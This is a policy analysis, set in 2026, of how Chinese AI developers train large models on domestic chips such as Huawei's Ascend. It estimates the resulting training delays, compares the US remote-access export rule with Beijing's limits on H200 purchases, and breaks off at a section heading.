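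OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1. When DeepSeek previewed V4, it compared the model with GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt wider. R1 had followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months, so by DeepSeek's estimate the company was roughly as far behind in April 2026 as it had been in January 2025. Investors still took V4 seriously, and shares in Z.AI and MiniMax each fell about 9% on the day it came out.

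## What do models trained on Chinese chips show?

Several Chinese developers have trained large language models on domestic chips from start to finish, so other firms won't necessarily fail as DeepSeek did in 2025. The largest of these models is LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. It is about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the two companies opened their previews on the same day in April 2026. Training on Chinese chips can therefore work at close to frontier scale. It is much less clear how long this training takes, because the developers haven't said when their runs began and ended.

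| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Domestic chips | Stages done on them | Speed reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek Spark X1, April 2025 | 70 billion | Ascend 910B | All | 73% of an Nvidia A800 |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS, 2025 | 36 billion | Not named | Pre-training | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training, by a Huawei-led team | None |
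| Meituan LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | More than 50,000, maker not named | All | Utilisation up 1.5-fold, starting point not given |
| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All | 93% of equivalent Nvidia computing power |

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan released the finished LongCat model on 30 June 2026. It was the largest model yet to be trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). Two weeks earlier, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) had stated that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat's preview was already public by then, so Shen's claim depends on whether Meituan counts as a top developer.

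Meituan hasn't said who made the chips. *LongCat-2.0*, the description Meituan published with the model, calls them only "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and the term fits Huawei's Ascend chips as well as some rival chips. Many observers infer that Meituan used Ascend 910Cs or similar chips, according to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. Insiders put the number of chips at 50,000 to 60,000, gmt8press (2026) reports.

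The run seems to have been stable. Meituan says it pre-trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without reverting to an earlier checkpoint. It also reportedly cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold. The starting utilisation isn't given, so the rise could be from 10% to 15% or from 27% to 40%, which would imply very different training times.

Meituan does give one figure that allows a rough estimate. By the rule of thumb in the first section, the run took

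6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This matches the training run in the earlier example, which 8,192 H200s could finish in 40 days. Meituan says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", which means at least two million, equivalent to 50,000 chips running for 40 days. On these figures, Meituan needed about six domestic chips to do the work of one H200. If the chips were 910Cs, they did useful arithmetic at only about 7% of their peak speed, less than half the rate in the worst case considered earlier.

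That estimate could be too harsh. Meituan may have counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, or used a slower chip, and either could double the 7%. The rule of thumb also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, and Meituan trained LongCat on hundreds of billions of tokens with contexts a million tokens long. The total might also include abandoned trial runs, though the computing used on those would be a drawback of switching too. Even with generous allowances, the chips probably did much less useful work than H200s would have.

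Meituan seems to have made up for inefficient chips by using many of them. This can keep a training run short, but only for a firm that can get 50,000 chips.

The release dates don't show a long delay. Meituan's previous large model, described in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), came out in September 2025 with 560 billion parameters, of which it used 27 billion per token on average. The preview of LongCat-2.0 followed less than eight months later with nearly three times as many parameters, though Meituan may have started work on it long before releasing Flash. The sixteen months between DeepSeek's V3 and V4 are a poor comparison because they include DeepSeek's own failed run on Ascend chips.

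In Meituan's tests, LongCat-2.0 came close to the leading American models at coding. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 69.2%. LongCat-2.0 trailed the American models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 88.9% against their 91.3% to 94.3%. Most of the American scores come from the developers' own reports, so the test conditions may have differed. Differences of one or two points don't mean much, but the ten-point gap with Opus 4.8 probably does.

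### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom published the weights of Xing4.1-Preview in November 2026 and formally launched it on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026). The company had already trained its TeleChat models on Ascend chips, so its results are a better guide to what an experienced Ascend team can do than to how a team switching from Nvidia would fare.

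The engineers designed the model around the chip. The 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at simpler element-by-element arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. Each extra layer in a network adds more of the work the chip is weaker at. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's researchers compared a 60-layer design with a 45-layer one that had wider experts and a similar number of parameters. They chose the 45-layer design, which trained about 10% faster.

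China Telecom's engineers also spread every layer of the model across the chips. In a common alternative, each group of chips holds some of the layers, and later groups have to wait for results from earlier ones. The engineers then assigned one step of the weight update, which many chips had been repeating, to a single chip for each matrix. On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, the two changes cut the time for one training step from 36.4 seconds to 28.9.

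In a livestream in late November, the team said its 910Cs first ran at 60% of the efficiency of equivalent Nvidia computing power and reached 93% after tuning. It also said the cluster was available 96% of the time and that recovery time after a failure had fallen from three hours to minutes. These figures come from 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

If the claims are right, poor software adds very little to China Telecom's training time. If the Nvidia chips would reach 40% utilisation, the 910Cs would reach 37%. At that utilisation and with 96% availability, 8,192 of them would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 51 days, compared with 40 for H200s. Almost all of the difference would come from the 910C's lower peak speed.

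This is far better than the estimate for Meituan, but there are reasons for caution. 量子位 helped to host the livestream, so its article isn't an independent check. The team gave a comparison with Nvidia rather than a measured utilisation, and that comparison depends on how well tuned the Nvidia system was. The step times in the technical report don't resolve the uncertainty, because they come from sequences of 262,144 tokens, for which attention takes up so much of the arithmetic that the rule of thumb no longer works.

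Xing4.1's training run was also smaller than LongCat-2.0's. China Telecom's launch figures don't include the number of training tokens, but if there were 20 trillion, the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of LongCat-2.0's.

On the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, Xing4.1 tied for third place in November's ranking for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It scored 96.2, according to 凤凰网, just behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, two small, fast models that both scored 96.6. Scores this close to 100 make it hard to tell good models apart. Xing4.1 also came third in coding, with 73.3. These are respectable results, but they don't show that Xing4.1 matches the best American models.

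China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model on Ascend chips and has run into problems that it didn't have with a 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one, which should have made it better, but it did worse on evaluations. The team traced this to small differences between the calculations used in training and in inference, which hadn't caused problems in the smaller model. Engineers had to go through the network layer by layer to make the results match. Some data that had caused no trouble in the smaller run also produced spikes in the larger one. A successful run on domestic chips is therefore only limited evidence that the same firm can complete a bigger one.

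### Three months, according to iFlytek

iFlytek, a voice-recognition company in Hefei, is unusual in having put a public figure on the delay. Its founder, Liu Qingfeng, said in 2025 that using domestic chips could add three months to the development of a model, according to Jiang, in *Tech war*. Liu attributed this to the extra computing resources the company needed without Nvidia's chips and mature software.

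iFlytek's efficiency figures make the three months plausible. At the end of 2024, training on its Ascend 910Bs was 25% as efficient as on Nvidia's A800, a version of the older A100 made for the Chinese market. By the time Liu spoke, the figure was 73%. At 25%, a run that would take one month on A800s takes four, so slow training alone could account for the whole delay. At 73%, the run takes about six weeks. If Liu's three months described the company's first models on Ascend, later ones should have lost less time.

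To achieve this improvement, iFlytek solved more than 500 hardware and software problems on its Ascend cluster in 2024 and optimised over 150 operators, according to its slides for investors (科大讯飞, 2025). In a written record for investors from the same month, the company attributes the difficulty to weaknesses in the software available for domestic chips (科大讯飞, 2025). In that record, the starting efficiency is 55% of an A100's, rather than 25% of an A800's. The two Nvidia chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the figures probably refer to different jobs. The slides show separate results for speech models, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, among others.

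The result was the Spark X1 reasoning model, which iFlytek upgraded in April 2025. The company said the upgraded model matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in overall performance, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025). R1 had come out three months earlier, so even by iFlytek's own account, its model was only level with the best models of the previous winter. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model than o1, in the same week as the upgrade.

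Beijing's mandate did not cause this delay, because iFlytek would have needed domestic chips anyway. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in October 2019, which barred it from buying advanced American chips. The three months are still a useful estimate of how much time the technical change adds. They match the figure that an unnamed Chinese technology executive gave the Financial Times in 2025, but that executive may have worked for iFlytek, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent.

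### Small models and single stages

ByteDance revealed in December 2026 that it had pre-trained Seed-OSS, its 2025 family of open models, on domestic chips. Zhu Wenjia, who has a leading role in post-training at the company, said the work had given it a lot of experience for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips. Zhu didn't name the chips or say how many ByteDance had used. Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than a frontier model, and ByteDance's best-known models belong to a different line. Zhu said domestic chips might provide key support for large-scale training in the future, which suggests that they weren't yet doing so at ByteDance.

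The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro involved a much larger model but only the last part of its training. A team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen post-trained it on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, according to a Shenzhen government social media post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). This was technically difficult because the chips had to hold the entire model and keep its parts synchronized. But DeepSeek had already done the pre-training, probably on Nvidia chips, and had released its own finished version six weeks earlier. The post gave no training time or test scores, so it isn't clear whether the new version was better than DeepSeek's.

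Shen links Z.AI's GLM-Image to domestic chips, along with LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro. GLM-Image is an image generator, and image generators are usually far smaller than leading language models, so it is poor evidence about whether Z.AI could pre-train its flagship on domestic chips.

Huawei had trained models on Ascend chips, including its Pangu language models, before most of these companies did. MindVL, which answers questions about images, was also trained on Ascend. In *MindVL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to change what they called the common perception that Ascend was unsuitable for this kind of training. They wrote their own training software. They also replaced one type of operation, convolution, with matrix multiplication because Huawei's software ran convolutions inefficiently.

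The researchers built the larger version of MindVL, which has 671 billion parameters, by taking DeepSeek-V3, a finished model, and training it further on about 106 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took at most 2.4 × 10²² operations, about a four-hundredth of LongCat-2.0's pre-training. The parameter count alone makes this look like an early frontier run, so such counts can be very misleading without the number of tokens and the stage of training.

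### Failures rarely become public

Developers announce the training runs that work. The public learned of DeepSeek's failed attempt from a Financial Times report, not from the company, as The Decoder noted. By September 2026 Huawei counted more than 40 models trained on its Ascend chips and CANN software, 量子位 reports. That count can't give a success rate, because it leaves out any attempts that failed in private.

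Announcements can also leave out the earlier stages of a successful project. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but that claim covers only the pre-training run that produced LongCat-2.0. Meituan hasn't said how long it took to get its software ready for that run. The preparation may have taken a few weeks or most of a year, and it matters as much as the run itself for measuring delay.

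Most of the companies involved gain from good news about domestic chips. Huawei sells them, and China Telecom is state-owned. iFlytek told investors that many government bodies and state-owned companies needed AI systems built on domestic chips, and described self-reliance as its future advantage over competitors. But iFlytek could also benefit from stressing how hard the chips are to use. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Liu, who sits in China's national legislature, proposed special financial support for companies that train language models on domestic chips. Liu's three-month figure suits both aims, because it makes the switch sound difficult enough to deserve a subsidy but short enough to be worthwhile.

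The public list probably leaves out some completed models as well as many failures. ByteDance released Seed-OSS in 2025 but didn't confirm which country's chips it had used until December 2026, and Meituan still hasn't named its supplier. A company that does business abroad may not want to advertise its dealings with Huawei, which is under American sanctions. The missing failures are the bigger problem for estimating delays, because firms probably lost the most time on them.

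China Telecom has been more open than most. In late November it broadcast the control screens of its training cluster for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips, according to Chi and Xu. The company also announced its trillion-parameter run before finishing it, so outsiders will be able to tell if the model arrives late or never appears.

### The nearest thing to a frontier run

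LongCat-2.0 is the closest example of a frontier pre-training run on domestic chips. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on these chips. The training used about as much compute as the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so by that standard it was a frontier run for a Chinese developer.

LongCat-2.0 took far less computation to train than the leading American labs are thought to use. Zhu said that, by industry estimates, those labs now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. A model with LongCat's 48 billion active parameters would need about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on that much text, nearly six times as many as LongCat-2.0 took. The largest American models probably also use more parameters per token, which would widen the gap. The multiple is only approximate, because the 200 trillion figure is an outsider's guess and Zhu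 cited it while explaining why ByteDance had fallen behind.

The chips aren't responsible for all of that difference. Zhu thought at least half of the American labs' data might be synthetic, meaning written by other models. To get 100 trillion usable tokens, a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard most of them. Chinese developers that used only Nvidia chips have also trained on much less data. LongCat-2.0 is therefore strong evidence that domestic chips can support the largest runs Chinese firms were doing in early 2026, but it doesn't show whether they could support one six times as large.

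Alibaba may soon provide a better test of how much the switch delays development. Its Qwen team was already training its next model on the company's own T-Head chips, according to a 19 November headline in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). Qwen has long released models regularly, so an unusually long wait for the next one would be easier to spot than a delay at Meituan or China Telecom.

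## Are the delays of late 2026 due to Beijing's rules or Washington's?

Most of the delay that Chinese developers were forecasting in late November 2026 came from Washington. A new American rule threatened their access to the Nvidia chips they rented abroad, which Beijing had never told them to give up. Beijing also kept most licensed H200s off the mainland, which left the firms with fewer chips to fall back on. Some of the problems predated the rule. Z.AI was already losing access to the American models it learned from, and MiniMax had been short of computing power throughout the development of its latest model.

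### The American rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement stopped a Chinese firm from buying Blackwell chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but not from renting them from a Singaporean cloud company that had bought them. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) still described this loophole as open on 6 November.

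BIS closed most of it with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms using remote computing to get round existing controls. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, so slowing training in China is one of the rule's stated aims.

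Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Anywhere in the world, suppliers also need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power, and the operator needs one if it starts doing so later. The exemption for American companies doesn't cover this second requirement, so Oracle would need a licence to keep serving Tencent from South-East Asia.

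The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit works out at

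12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation and running 90% of the time, 758 H100s would need about 14 months for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which 8,192 H200s could finish in 40 days. For the newer B300s, the limit is about 220 chips, because TPP includes their very fast four-bit arithmetic. Smaller rentals remain legal and would be useful for experiments or answering customers' queries. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because linked data centres count together.

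Data centres that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, they risk losing access to new chips. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some of these services may continue. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could therefore keep that work on rented chips and save their own for AI models.

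The rule also affects chips that Chinese firms design, because it gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a processor they make for such a firm falls outside American controls. Chinese designers planned to have about a million of their 2026 AI chips made abroad, so the rule could reduce the supply of the chips that Beijing wants developers to buy.

### Kimi K3 and the chips abroad

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best example of what a Chinese developer could do with foreign chips. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that it ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability.

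About a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and had used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". His wording leaves open whether the chips in Thailand trained K3. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

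Ferreira (2026) points out in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, if Kratsios is right about the servers, Moonshot got round both governments' controls. However, no known Chinese rule stopped Moonshot from using the chips in Thailand. It is less clear whether American law did, because Morrison Foerster call the government's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

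A rough calculation shows why a developer would go to this trouble. If Moonshot trained K3 on 35 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the run took

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This training run would take about five weeks on 8,192 GB300s at the same 40% utilisation. The same number of Ascend 910Cs would take five and a half months at 30% utilisation, running 80% of the time. A company that releases a major model every six months would spend almost the whole cycle on the training run alone.

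Smuggled chips probably supplied much less computing power than rented ones. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). With eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 B300s, which would need about three years to pre-train a model like K3. Larger smuggled clusters may exist, and American officials say DeepSeek used one. But smugglers have to move and hide every machine, while Tencent could lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle under an ordinary contract.

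*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for Kimi K4, which it planned to make significantly larger than K3. By early November it was approaching data centres in Europe. *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it mainly wanted inference capacity but also asked about training clusters. The American rule covers Europe too, so Moonshot can no longer rent a large cluster there unless BIS grants a licence.

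### What Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot expect

Tencent and Alibaba both commented on earnings calls within days of the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) similarly summarises his message as saying that the American embargo slows AI until domestic suppliers catch up.

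Lau didn't say how many months Tencent would lose. According to the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*, Tencent previewed Hy3 in late April and Hy4 on 28 August, and released the finished Hy4 on 4 November. If it kept previewing a new generation every four months, Hy5 would be due around the end of December, so a delay of more than a few weeks should be visible early in 2027.

Tencent has already changed its plans because of the rule. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said the company was withdrawing from some prepaid contracts for computing power. He expected no harm to the cloud business, because Tencent could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. It is technically plausible that training would suffer and inference would not, which makes Lau's warning more credible. But Tencent had also decided to give more of its computing power to paying customers,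 and its revenue from renting out GPUs grew by more than 30% in a quarter. That decision may account for part of any delay to Hunyuan.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the company's products and services in 2027. He suggested growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%. Ganglani puts growth in AI and cloud revenue at 53% in the latest quarter. Wu said it was "too early at this stage" to know what would happen to the Qwen models.

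Wu also said that Alibaba's T-Head chips were "already capable of fully supporting the training" of very large models. If so, Alibaba's problem is that it has too few of them. But he had a strong reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Warning that Qwen would be late would have undercut that praise, so his caution about Qwen is weak evidence that the models are on schedule.

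The most dramatic warning came from Moonshot, which said its six-month release cycle could more than double without overseas computing. K3 came out in July, so its successor would be due around January 2027 and was not yet late in early December. However, Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, that sum would buy 3,750 B300s. Matching them would take about 18,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% utilisation.

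The rule wouldn't fully explain a longer wait for K4. A significantly larger model takes longer to train on any chip. Moonshot was also short of computing power well before November. It suspended new subscriptions in July because K3 had attracted more users than the company could serve, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

### Z.AI and the blocks on distillation

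Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion. The News International attributes the delay so far to American developers' measures against distillation, and reports that the overseas computing rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The article is a second-hand press summary, so it is weaker evidence than Tencent's statement.

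Given the timing, the rule can explain a further delay much better than it can explain the missed date. Z.AI would have had to do most of the training for a November release before the rule took effect on the 19th, and existing rentals could continue for another 90 days.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can send an American model many thousands of difficult problems and train on its worked answers. Otherwise, it has to pay experts to write the answers or let its own model find them after many failed attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore built systems to detect and block customers who collect answers on this scale. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling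 Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and could fall nine months behind if they lost distillation completely. On that estimate, the blocks on distillation would add three to six months even if DeepSeek kept all its chips. The blocks would probably also worsen the chip shortage, because a lab that can't copy worked answers has to use computing power to generate and check its own.

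Neither the Chinese mandate nor the American chip rule caused any of this, since the companies that own the models put the blocks in place. Beijing's limits on the H200 are also unlikely to have hurt Z.AI, because Washington put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 and would probably have refused it the chips anyway.

### MiniMax redesigned its model to save memory

MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December and hasn't reported missing a date. But its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model only 50 out of 100 at a company event three days later. Chi and Xu report that he said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint and a stronger version would follow soon.

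凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026) reports that at the same event Yan also mentioned an immature model design, unfinished software systems and a lack of good data. MiniMax rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the year. When it developed M3, M4's disappointing predecessor, only one department had worked on language models. Work on M4's design began about a year before its release, so the November rule can't have caused the shortage that shaped the design.

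MiniMax responded by reducing the model's need for high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest hardware. When a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, in this memory. M4 reads only a small part of the cache at each step and keeps most of it on solid-state drives, which are far cheaper and slower. To limit the delay, the model predicts which parts it will need next and loads them while the chip is still working on the previous layer. MiniMax reports that M4 needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version and generates text at eight times the throughput. Yan claimed a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months, which presumably combines several improvements.

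These savings helped with training as well as serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempts. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation took 30–40% of its research and development computing power. It also says M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The models differ as well as the chips, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better.

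M4 was competitive despite Yan's low mark. It tied for first among open models on Artificial Analysis's index, behind 11 closed models, according to 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. The reviewer had also heard that several other Chinese developers had postponed their releases until January. This is hearsay, but it would fit with what happened at Z.AI.

MiniMax blames part of its difficulty on the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory in China. Washington bans exports of that memory to China, so American export controls can partly cause a shortage of Chinese chips, even when it is Beijing that tells firms to use those chips.

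### Sorting the delays by cause

A mandate deprives a firm only of the foreign chips it could otherwise have obtained, so the table groups chips by what Beijing and Washington allowed. It lists each delay with the chips that would have prevented or shortened it.

| | Washington allows the chips | Washington restricts the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing allows them | Rented Nvidia chips abroad before 19 November 2026: no delay from either policy | Rented Nvidia chips abroad under the new rule: Tencent's next Hunyuan, Alibaba's cloud, Moonshot's K4, any further slip in GLM-5.5 |
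| Beijing discourages them | H20s from August 2025, H200s for most of 2026, and the Nvidia chips DeepSeek already owned in 2025: DeepSeek's failed Ascend run, perhaps part of MiniMax's shortage | Blackwells inside mainland China: perhaps the rest of MiniMax's shortage |

The forecasts from Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot belong at the top right. Each company made its forecast in response to a change in American policy, and Beijing had no known objection to the chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascends belongs at the bottom left, because the company had Nvidia chips available and switched after officials encouraged it to.

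The shortage of Blackwells inside China is harder to attribute to one government. Washington bars their sale, so they would stay unavailable even if Beijing ended its pressure. If Washington lifted the ban, Beijing might still hold them back, as it did the H200s. MiniMax hasn't said which foreign chips it tried and failed to get, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its shortage each government caused.

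Z.AI's missed November date doesn't belong in the table. It would count as a delay caused by American export controls only if GLM-5.5 were delayed further because Z.AI had lost access to rented chips.

### How much computing power Beijing held back

No official source estimates how many H20s and H200s Chinese firms would have bought without Beijing's pressure. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made licences possible for the H200 and weaker chips. Any such chips that Washington approved but Beijing kept out count as supply lost to Beijing's mandate.

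China lost little training power by going without H20s. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips in the first half of 2026. Even if Beijing caused the whole fall and every missing chip was an H20, the missing chips' combined 16-bit speed would equal that of only about 80,000 H200s. The loss for inference would be larger, because the H20 has more than four-fifths of the H200's memory bandwidth.

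The H200 matters more. By August, ByteDance and Tencent were together about 180,000 H200s short of what Washington had cleared them to buy, which is a low estimate because it covers only those two companies. A high estimate is 600,000, which includes all the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong in early November.

The high figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. A server with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier, or about $37,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.4 billion of H200-family chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would be only about 65,000 chips. At half the price, it would be 130,000. For the high figure to be right, Nvidia would have to have sold most of the chips in an earlier quarter or not yet counted them as sold.

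Chi and Xu put all the AI computing power in China at the end of September at 2,592 exaFLOPS (1 exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the missing H200s would have added between 7% and 23% to it. Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese developers' computing power, which implies that these centres add about 43% to what developers have at home.

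If the American rule removed all that overseas capacity, it would take away about two to six times as much computing power as Beijing's limits on the H200. If BIS licensed half of that capacity, the loss could be slightly smaller than the high estimate for the H200s. These comparisons are rough because the national total includes government and university computers, as well as idle machines. But they suggest that Washington's rule is the larger threat unless BIS grants many licences.

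### How the two policies combine at Tencent

A more detailed comparison is easiest for Tencent, because outsiders have figures for both its H200 allowance and a large overseas lease. The table counts only those two sources of computing power, in H200 equivalents. It assumes the 100,000 GPUs from Oracle are all B300s, each with about two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H200.

| | Tencent keeps the Oracle lease | Tencent loses the Oracle lease |
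|---|---|---|
| Beijing admits all 100,000 H200s | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Beijing admits 10,000 H200s | 260,000 | 10,000 |

Losing the lease reduces Tencent's computing power by the equivalent of 250,000 H200s, whatever Beijing does, while Beijing's restriction reduces it by the equivalent of 90,000. By this measure, the loss from Washington's rule is almost three times as large. However, if the leased GPUs are no faster than H200s, the two losses are nearly equal.

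The extra 90,000 H200s would shorten a computing job by about a quarter if Tencent kept the lease, but would multiply its remaining capacity by ten if it lost it. Tencent's real position is less extreme, because it also has older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, and a single training run wouldn't use everything. Still, Beijing's restriction hurt firms much more from November, even though Chinese policy hadn't changed. Firms had been able to manage without most of their H200s while they could rent Blackwells in South-East Asia.

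The months of delay also can't be divided neatly between the two governments, because either one could make Tencent's loss much smaller. Washington could license the lease, and Beijing could let in the H200s from Hong Kong.

### Would the firms admit it if Beijing were to blame?

Chinese executives have good reasons to blame Washington in public. The state planning agency has to approve each purchase of H200s, so a company that criticised the policy could endanger its next application. Blaming the United States carries little risk at home and might even help win concessions while BIS is accepting comments. The executives were also responding to analysts, and the first question on Tencent's call was about the American rule, so Lau's remarks are no evidence that the missing H200s did no harm.

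The firms' actions are harder to dismiss. Tencent began pulling out of contracts it had already paid for, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal. Neither would have done this just to please Beijing. Reuters' four unnamed sources on the firms' 2027 chip budgets also blamed Washington. They had less to fear from officials than an executive speaking on the record would, though some may still have wanted to protect their companies.

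The American rule better explains why Tencent and Alibaba expected their plans to change, because it was only days old when they issued their warnings, while Beijing's restrictions had been in place for months. Public statements probably understate how much Beijing contributed to the shortage that existed before November, though, given how far H200 prices had risen on the mainland.

In early December the warnings were still mostly forecasts, since data centres already serving Chinese firms had more than two months left to apply for licences. But Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a headline in The News International on 26 November, so plans to expand there were already in trouble. If Beijing admitted the H200s in Hong Kong while the American rule stayed in force, outsiders could judge much better how far each government was responsible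 for the delays. A quick return to normal release schedules would mean that Beijing's restriction had mattered more than the companies were willing to say.

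## How far does lost computing power set a model back?

A developer that loses half its computing power falls about five months behind where it would otherwise have been, if model quality depends only on the size of training runs. Algorithms, experiments and data also matter, and allowing for them widens the plausible range to about two to nine months. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by one to eight months in 2026, depending on the test. The gap grew in late 2025, soon after Beijing began pressing firms to use domestic chips, and then shrank. Too much else changed at the same time to attribute either shift to the mandate.

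### Turning lost chips into lost months

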